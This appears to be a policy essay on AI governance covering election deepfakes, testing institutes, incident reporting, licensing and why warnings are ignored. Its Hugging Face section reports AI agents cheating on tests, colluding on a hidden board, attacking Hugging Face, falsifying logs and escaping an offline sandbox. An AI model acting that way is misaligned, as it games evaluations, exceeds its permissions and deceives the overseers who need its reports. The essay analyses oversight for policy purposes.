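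Conversations with chatbots may influence voters more than fake videos do. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about ten points. However, the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and a real campaign would struggle to get undecided voters to do that. Some of the chatbots made inaccurate claims.

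Bernardi and colleagues list measures against AI-made election deception at each stage of their framework, and recent cases show how some of these measures work in practice.

**Avoidance** includes criminal penalties and checks that social media accounts belong to real people. It is uncertain whether courts will impose such penalties or uphold laws against deepfakes. A political consultant who sent voters a fake recording of President Biden in 2024 received a $6 million federal fine, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. Two months later, a federal judge struck down two California laws against election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with federal protections for websites and the other because it restricted free speech.

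**Defence** covers public awareness campaigns, software that detects AI content, and provenance records, which show where an image came from and who edited it. Provenance records are most useful for proving that a video is genuine. A missing record is little evidence that a video is fake, since most ordinary videos don't have one. Election campaigns and broadcasters can prepare more directly by agreeing who will confirm or deny a clip within an hour, and through which channels.

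**Remedy** means investigating and, in an extreme case, rerunning the election. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, citing among other things the hidden use of digital technology and AI in the campaign. The new election did not finish until May 2025. A rerun leaves a country waiting months for its next president, and many voters may see it as a way to overturn a result that officials disliked. The law should set the standard of proof for a rerun before anyone knows who has won.

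### How fast each area can act

| Area | Fastest response | Wider change | Regular indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An archive can change its rules in a day | Universities and funders could stop rewarding the number of papers, which would take years | Monthly submissions |
| Schools | A teacher can change an assignment within a week | New national exams take several years | Exam results and student surveys, mostly yearly |
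| Courts | A judge can act in the case at hand | National rules take about three years in the US federal courts | Yearly filings, and a private database of AI inventions |
| Elections | Campaigns and platforms can respond within hours | New laws take months or years, and courts may strike them down | None that covers most deception |

Of the four areas, research has the best data, and a single organisation can act on it, yet arXiv waited until submissions had doubled. Elections have the worst data and a fixed deadline. A false clip that appears two days before a vote leaves no time for a review, so election authorities have to decide how to respond before the campaign starts.

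Election authorities could also start collecting the missing data. For every suspected fake that a campaign or voter reports, they could record when it appeared, how many people saw it, whether it was false and how long the correction took. They would miss much of what spreads in private messages, but after two or three elections they would know whether corrections were getting faster or slower.

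## Who does the monitoring, and with what powers

Every trigger needs people to run it. They have to collect information, judge whether AI has reached a milestone, decide on the response, and carry it out. For the plan to replace water companies' control software, a government could divide these four jobs like this:

| Job | Who does it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Collect information | A testing institute runs new models on simulated attacks | Continuous |
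| Judge whether AI has reached the milestone | A panel of outside specialists publishes its finding | 14 days |
| Decide on the response | A minister starts the agreed work or publishes a reason for blocking it | 14 days |
| Carry it out | The water regulator and the companies replace the software | 16 months |

Judging and deciding take four weeks here. They took eight months in the earlier example, where officials had agreed on nothing beforehand.

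One body should not do all four jobs, because its interest in one can distort how it does another. A ministry that has to pay for the response has a reason to find that AI has not reached the milestone, while an agency whose budget grows with every alarm has a reason to find that it has. Until 2010, British chancellors approved the economic forecasts behind their own budgets, and the forecasts tended to understate future borrowing. The Office for Budget Responsibility now makes the forecasts, while the chancellor still decides on taxes and spending.

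Australia plans a similar split for AI, in which a new regulator would enforce mandatory safety rules for frontier AI companies and the Australian AI Safety Institute would give it technical advice. The government announced the plan in November 2026, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). It has not yet published draft legislation or said which companies the rules would cover.

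Dividing the work also adds handovers, which take time, and lets each body blame another for a delay. The panel and the minister in the table therefore have deadlines.

### A central unit or one in each ministry

Few people can test a frontier model well, and AI companies can pay them more than a government can. A government with 30 such specialists could put two in each of 15 ministries, or keep them in one team that tests each model once and shares the results. IFP recommends a central team for the United States. Health, cybersecurity and finance agencies would use the team's evaluations to manage the risks in their own fields.

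But a central team is unlikely to notice that a court's rules assume claims are slow to draft, and it cannot change those rules. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a framework that ministries, courts and regulators could each use, mainly for the AI systems they adopt themselves. The framework has six layers, illustrated here with a benefits department that uses AI to process claims.

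| Layer | What the institution does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability intelligence | Tracks what AI can do, how reliably, and for how long without help | Learns that new models can complete a typical claim |
| Risk tiering | Classifies each use by type of risk, sector and how easily people can reverse an error | Puts stopping someone's payments in the highest tier |
| Conditional controls | Sets "if-then" triggers that tighten controls automatically | Suspends automated refusals if successful appeals double |
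| Defence in depth | Combines several safeguards because any one may fail | Logs every decision and has staff recheck a sample |
| Sociotechnical implementation | Redesigns jobs, training and responsibilities around the system | Gives caseworkers the time and authority to overrule it |
| Learning and revision | Reviews incidents, near misses and model updates every three or six months | Lowers the appeals threshold after a near miss |

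Only the first layer needs people who can test frontier models, so a central team could supply it to everyone. The other layers belong in the ministries because they depend on knowing the institution's work and having authority over it.

Xavier wants the framework to stay usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Senior officials would approve the thresholds, and each institution would map who is responsible for what, from the developer to the auditor. Xavier doesn't suggest any thresholds, though, and built the framework from existing reports and research without testing it.

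### The bodies that exist now

| Body | Mandate | Money and people | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests frontier models and researches safeguards | About $80 million a year, more than 100 technical staff | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| US testing centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | Tests models for national security risks and helps write voluntary standards | About $10 million a year | Voluntary agreements with developers |
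| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | More than 125 staff, paid by the European Commission | Can demand information, and access to models the Act covers |
| EU scientific panel | Advises the AI Office and warns it about risky models | Up to 60 outside experts | Can ask the Commission to request information |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarises research for governments | More than 100 experts and a small secretariat | None |
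| UN scientific panel | Summarises evidence on non-military AI every year | 40 experts | None |

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the Office, has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the EU market. But the EU AI Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, so the Office has much less power to examine a US company's internal models.

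The British institute has no power to give orders, but its judgements reach people in government who do. According to WSOC-TV, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the institute believes, but is not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027.

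The two international panels can give governments a shared account of the evidence, which helps when countries distrust each other's testing bodies. Neither recommends particular policies. They work mostly from public evidence, and because they publish their main reports once a year, they are too slow to operate a trigger. The UN panel also lacks full political support; the United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026.

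IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million and 184 staff for the US centre, or about $460,000 per employee. At that rate, the centre's current $10 million would pay for about 22 people. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, has suggested $50–100 million.

IFP also wants the centre to place staff inside AI companies. These staff would learn about models long before release, but they might come to share the company's outlook or hope for a job there. The US nuclear regulator faces the same problem, so it moves its resident inspectors to a different plant after at most seven years. AI inspectors should probably move much sooner, because there are few AI companies and they pay high salaries.

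### CAISSI and the Super Intelligence Force

The US centre has had three names in three years. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes the centre's new emphasis on US competitiveness and foreign threats. After Trump's "Super Intelligence" order of September 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

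Losing its leaders has probably damaged CAISSI more than changing its name did. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the administration hired a director in April and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. It also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some work still appears through partners. In October the company Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks that it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

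The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

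IFP also wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. That access is dangerous mainly if the centre doesn't publish its findings, because outsiders then cannot tell whether officials ignored a warning or never received one. Congress could require the centre to publish a summary of every evaluation within, say, 30 days, and to send the full version to the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees.

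The Super Intelligence Force, by contrast, is a task force meant to coordinate federal AI policy. Trump announced it on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force has 120 days to write a report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that it will consider whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches.

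The Force has already told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Outside audits were among the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in September, TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. By early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies kept these commitments.

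A task force can act quickly, but the next president can quickly abolish it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report very large training runs, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticises the Force for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

### What companies have to report

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal without permission. The prime minister made this public on 23 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and has proposed rules that would require companies to report incidents rapidly.

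California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. But both laws define incidents narrowly, and IFP says neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that its unreleased models escaped and carried out attacks in July.

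The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced that month, was meant to cover more of what happens inside companies. The original text required developers to report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours, including those involving internal models, and to regularly send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using those models.

Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, so a government tracking automated AI research would also need routine figures, such as how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed and how often people review AI's work. IFP wants companies to publish such figures voluntarily and would reserve legal duties for risk management and incidents. Voluntary publication would be enough for general research, but a company could stop publishing a figure just as it approached a threshold. Companies should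 therefore be required to report any figure that a trigger depends on, even if only the monitoring body sees it.

### Laws that can change with the evidence

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and takes on extra duties such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting incidents. A fixed threshold like this goes out of date. Xavier notes that many recent gains came from refining models after their main training or letting them compute for longer before answering, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold.

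The Act therefore lets the Commission change the number, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, a rule the Commission makes under powers lawmakers have given it. The European Parliament and the national governments have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect without a new law.

The Commission can also place an individual model in the stricter category, based on evidence such as its test results and number of business users. The scientific panel can prompt this by sending a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a specific risk across the EU or belongs in that category. This partly separates assessing models from enforcing the rules, though the Commission chooses the panel's members and decides whether to act on an alert. An alert would be harder to ignore if the Commission had to publish it with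 a reply.

California uses a slower method. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change these definitions, but only the legislature can change them. If the legislature adopted the first recommendations in an ordinary bill during 2027, the changes would take effect in January 2028. During 2027, the AI time horizons that METR measures could grow roughly four- to tenfold.

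A law can also include a sunset clause, which makes a measure expire unless lawmakers renew it and so forces them to look at the evidence. Measures with these clauses often stay in force anyway. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave 16 of its new surveillance powers an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Sunset clauses can also end useful measures by accident. A US law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025, during a dispute over the federal budget. An AI law could reduce both problems by requiring an independent evaluation six months before the expiry date and allowing one short extension.

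Governments can use standby powers only after a defined event occurs. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers make emergency regulations, but these lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. A standby power for AI could let a government order hospitals to disconnect vulnerable systems when an independent panel confirms a threat. Short time limits matter because a government that holds such powers may find reasons to use them.

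### Limits set by courts and by conflict with the states

US courts have made it harder for agencies to stretch old laws to cover new technology. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. In February 2026 it ruled that a 1977 emergency law did not allow the president to impose tariffs. If Congress wants an agency to update AI thresholds, it should state which ones the agency may change, how often and on what evidence.

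Congress could not copy the EU's safeguard on delegated acts, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber cannot cancel an agency's decision on its own. Both chambers have to pass a resolution, which the president can veto.

Reporting duties can conflict with free speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to tell the state how they defined and handled hate speech. A duty to report facts, such as the date of a break-in, is probably easier to defend in court than a duty to publish opinions about risk.

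Federal and state governments also disagree about who should regulate AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not override those laws itself, because only Congress or a court can do that. A year later, three serious frontier AI bills were before Congress, and Hashim and colleagues point out that none of them would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the new Congress in January.

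### Early-warning reports

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, borrowed an idea from software security, where people who find a flaw tell those who can fix it before telling the public. Under their proposal, companies and researchers who find evidence of a dangerous AI capability would report it to a government clearinghouse, which would pass important reports to the agencies and companies that could prepare defences. If a developer discovered during training that its model could attack control systems, water companies might hear about it months before the model's release.

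The clearinghouse would depend on companies to look for dangerous capabilities and report them honestly. If reporting were voluntary, its staff might also avoid criticising the companies that supplied their information. Legal duties and whistleblower protections would reduce both problems.

Governments could also misuse the reports. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years to use it for spying. In 2017 someone leaked the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and attackers used it in the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England. A clearinghouse should therefore be a civilian body with a fixed deadline for telling defenders. The Super Intelligence Force would be a poor place for it, because its chair oversees the intelligence agencies.

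### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI without yet imposing heavy rules. They reason that AI might transform society within about ten years, and that a competent institution takes a long time to build. To address the evidence dilemma, they propose building the institution first and choosing most of the rules later.

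They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, secure ways for allies to share information, and the capacity to test models before release. They also want regulatory definitions that officials can update faster than a statute. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but place a negligible burden on companies. People who disagree about AI's dangers could therefore support the same preparations.

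Mandatory government testing, one item on their list, could delay a release by weeks, so it is doubtful that its burden would be low. They also write that almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good transition is worth doing despite its drawbacks. That reasoning would justify nearly any action, as would the C / L rule when applied to extreme catastrophes.

A bigger difficulty is that a future government inherits whatever powers this one builds. Information-gathering is the safest power to build early, because misusing it does less damage than misusing a power to ban models. Capacity can also decay, as CAISSI shows. Winter and Bullock's plan needs an institution with a budget and publication duties written into law, or the option may be gone by the time anyone wants to use it.

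### OpenAI's federal framework

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give the US centre that legal basis. Once the centre had enough staff, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. The centre could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Outside assessors certified by the centre would regularly examine internal models and progress towards recursive self-improvement, which tests tied to public releases would miss.

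This separates measurement from the decision to release, but the company that profits from the release still makes that decision. OpenAI does propose penalties for breaking the transparency and safety rules, and would bar federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems.

The deadline is the weakest part, because a developer could release its model without penalty if the centre failed to finish in time, even for lack of staff. If a thorough evaluation takes ten specialists a month, a centre with 20 could test only two models at once, and a third company that submitted its model that month could release it untested. Companies would therefore benefit from keeping the centre small. One remedy is to let the centre extend the deadline once and charge the developer for extra testers.

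OpenAI also proposes overriding state laws on the same risks. A single national standard would be simpler for companies, but if a president weakened the centre, states could not make up for it with their own laws.

The proposal does not settle how developers would choose and pay the outside assessors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on auditor selection and pay in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed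 several things at once, and AI evaluations are harder to recheck than pollution readings, but it is still good evidence against letting developers pick their own assessors.

### An industry-funded standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US securities firms under government oversight. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a board with a majority of independent technical experts. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The body would set benchmark thresholds for "Frontier-class" models and update them regularly, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*. Models from start-ups and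 universities would be exempt.

Industry funding could fix the shortage of money that has held back CAISSI. Hassabis argues that the body needs this funding to attract good staff and pay for large-scale testing. But members could threaten to withhold voluntary contributions after an unwelcome result. A levy set by law and based on each company's revenue would raise the same money and give the body more independence.

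The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that by September the three companies were preparing a safety body without government oversight, to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the White House had considered a public-private regulator, but the idea stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected. The new body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would write rules for incident reports and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would share that work with CAISSI.

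A private AI body is comparable to FINRA only if it is subject to oversight. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. For the most serious penalties, the power to overturn a decision afterward may not be enough. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the commission had reviewed the case. A private AI body that could keep a model off the market would probably need similar review.

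If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write the tests, they could choose ones that suit their own models, or make compliance too expensive for developers of open-weight models. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, used the word "cartel" about the leading US companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warned that this could look like "moat digging". Cohere, at least, has its own interests at stake, but the danger is real. Public drafts, seats for smaller developers and a right of appeal to a government agency would help.

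It is also unclear why Chinese developers would submit their models. The body could keep those models off the official US market, but people could still download open weights from elsewhere.

### Power to block a model

Amodei prefers a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with legal power to block unsafe models. The MONITOR Act, one of the three bills before Congress, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. A federal agency would depend less on the industry than an industry-funded body would, but a president could misuse it to punish a company or favour its rival.

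The White House has already used such power without a dedicated law. In mid-2026 it temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A licensing law could therefore limit presidential power as well as extend it, by requiring the agency to base each refusal on a published threshold, give written reasons and decide within 30 days. A company refused a licence could then appeal to a court, which would have a record of the evidence.

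## Why warnings often do not lead to action

A government can have good evidence and the legal power to act on it, and still wait until harm occurs. Researchers who study famines, pandemics and intelligence failures have described many such cases. In several, accurate forecasts reached the people in charge.

### Famine in Somalia, 2010–2011

Two monitoring services, one funded by the US government and one run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, began warning of a food crisis in Somalia in August 2010. They repeated the warnings for 11 months, and in March 2011 they said famine could follow if the spring rains failed. The rains did fail, but the large increase in aid came only after the UN declared a famine on 20 July 2011. Checchi and Robinson (2013) later estimated that 258,000 more people than normal died between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them children under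 five.

Rob Bailey's *Managing Famine Risk* (2013), written for the think tank Chatham House, argues that donors had the information they needed but saw more political risk in acting than in waiting. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the area, and US law made it a crime to give the group material support. Officials who sent food early could face a scandal if fighters stole it, while those who waited faced little criticism because few voters were watching yet.

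When drought returned in late 2016, donors responded much sooner. Agencies were reaching about three million people a month by mid-2017, and there was no famine. But al-Shabaab held less territory by then, and donors were still embarrassed by the deaths of 2011, so the better result doesn't show that the warnings had improved.

### Why officials wait

Nobody can identify the particular Somalis who survived because of the 2017 response, and anyone who spends money on prevention faces the same problem. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared US election results with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but not for money spent on preparation, although the study estimated that $1 of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. The costs of preparing fall now, on people who know they are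 paying. A company that has to delay a model can calculate its loss and hire lobbyists, while the hospital patients whom the delay might protect don't know who they are.

False alarms also damage the people who raise them. In 1976, after a soldier died of a new strain of swine flu, the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a pandemic that never came. Some of them developed a rare paralysing illness, and officials stopped the programme in December. The head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job within weeks. Acting on an alarm can be right even if most such alarms are false, but an official who remembers 1976 may still prefer to wait for certainty.

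Warnings sometimes go unheeded because no one is responsible for acting on them. The CIA learned in early 2000 that one member of al-Qaeda had a US visa and another had flown to Los Angeles, but nobody put them on a watchlist until August 2001, a few weeks before they helped hijack a plane. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that no one had been firmly in charge of the case. Each agency held part of the information and could assume that another was dealing with it.

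### The attack on Hugging Face

A comparable case occurred in AI in 2026. In May, METR published a report documenting 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI noticed irregular activity by its own agents that same month, Mission Local reports. The company later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

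OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and some of the problems it gave them were impossible. The agents found ways to cheat and exchanged tips on a hidden message board. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* explains that they also wrongly believed the grading system would fail them for cheating. So they tried to learn how the grading worked, and broke into Hugging Face as part of that effort. About 1,200 agents found the board and about 700 joined the attack. They falsified some of their activity logs, and some agents persuaded others to sacrifice their own attempts to get information for the group.

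These details come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which three researchers wrote after OpenAI invited them in. Under terms set by OpenAI, the team had six days at the company's offices, could study at most 18 days of an incident that lasted about two months, and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. The team had too much material to read, so it relied on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the team noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected any.

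The investigation provides good evidence of how the agents behaved but much less evidence of why the company missed them for so long, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

### Who acted afterwards

OpenAI made the attack public on 21 July.

| Date in 2026 | Weeks after disclosure | Action | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | 4 | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks | None |
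| 26 August | 5 | METR publishes its investigation | None |
| September | 6–10 | California sends OpenAI a subpoena | OpenAI has to respond |
| 20 September | 9 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models until 1 October | None |
| 28 September | 10 | OpenAI halts the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | None |
| 29 September | 10 | Six AI companies sign a White House accord | None |
| 16 November | 17 | California sues OpenAI | Depends on the court |
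| 30 November | 19 | Britain announces its plan for a G20 agreement | None yet |

OpenAI acted first, and some of its measures were expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on hold after the August pause ended. Under a new rule, staff are also expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

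These measures did not prevent another escape in September, when an agent in training got out of a supposedly offline environment and reached an outside chatbot. This led to the second pause. OpenAI then used AI agents to attack its own systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Since 1 October the company has trained its frontier models without live internet access.

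OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

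OpenAI can withdraw any of these rules without the agreement of anyone outside the company. It has said it will restore internet access when better safeguards justify it, but according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, it did not say what those safeguards would be.

### The law that did not apply

California already had a law, SB 53, that is meant to ease the evidence dilemma by producing more evidence about AI risks (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). But on 10 August an official from the state's emergency services office told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

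During drafting, lawmakers had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to events that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Deception by a model is reportable even if nobody is injured, but only if it happens outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were being evaluated. The law therefore excluded serious failures in which nobody gets hurt, which give the most useful warning.

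Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stricter bill, in September 2024, after eight members of Congress asked him to reject it and called the risks behind it "hypothetical". Supporters say the bill would have helped, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the attack. But Wiener was running for Congress when he said so, and the bill's annual audits could easily have missed something that lasted two months. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but changed its position after the attack. In August it asked California to require companies to monitor models for this kind of break-in during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

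Attorney General Rob Bonta instead sued OpenAI under older, more general laws, accusing it of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

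Even with a subpoena, investigators get information slowly from a company that contests it. California says OpenAI told Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, which is more than the company had disclosed publicly. But Bonta's office also says OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

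### Washington and London

President Trump's tone changed several times in the autumn. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and promised on the same day not to support guardrails. The accord's text does say that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

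In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Neither statement changed what companies are required to do.

The midterm elections on 3 November changed who can write the law. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives the Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to get a bill past a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 40 House Republicans to override a veto. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the result. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so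 members of Congress may disagree about what voters want them to do.

Wiblin lists steps Congress could take despite a veto threat. It could question company staff under oath about the July attack, or fund the US testing centre through a bill the president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers might attract enough Republican votes to override a veto.

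Britain's plan is more ambitious but slower. Prime Minister Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on four guardrails. According to WSOC-TV, these would require that people can control AI and step in, that developers are open with governments and the public, that independent experts have oversight, and that the technology stays out of the hands of "bad actors". The countries would sign in November 2027, 16 months after the attack. Also on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, another voluntary step.

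Four months after the disclosure, OpenAI had changed its practices a good deal, but no government had passed a law that would force it to report a similar attack. The governments' reasons for waiting match the older cases fairly well. Nobody was hurt, the costs of new rules would fall on a few large companies, and the state, Congress and the White House could each leave the rules to another. Unlike in the older cases, OpenAI was clearly responsible for dealing with the immediate problem, and it acted within weeks.

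### Resilience or restriction

People who agree that governments were too slow still disagree about what they should have done. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience, built through ordinary laws and budgets. They are wary of what they call extraordinary interventions, which restrict an activity before it has caused harm, burden companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. They think a measure needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has.

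Their main objection is that restrictions are brittle. If a country relies on keeping dangerous models out of reach, one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat the whole policy, and the damage would be greater if the country had neglected its other defences. They also expect restrictions to grow, because a government serious about keeping a capability from spreading would need to license models, limit open weights and perhaps control what researchers publish. In the 1990s, US officials restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations relaxed the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The White House's temporary export ban on two Anthropic models in 2026 gives some support to their worry about unchecked power.

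Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have invested too little in resilience. Building resilience requires many agencies, legislatures and local bodies to work together, which the US government does badly, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. Restrictions are also satisfying because they burden the companies that create the risk. The concession is awkward for Kapoor and Narayanan because their plan depends on normal policymaking, and if that has failed to produce resilience so far, the plan may fail too.

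Kapoor and Narayanan are answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI will change jobs slowly. But Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because dangerous abilities can emerge that even the developers did not expect, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan criticize him, fairly, for not saying which restrictions he wants.

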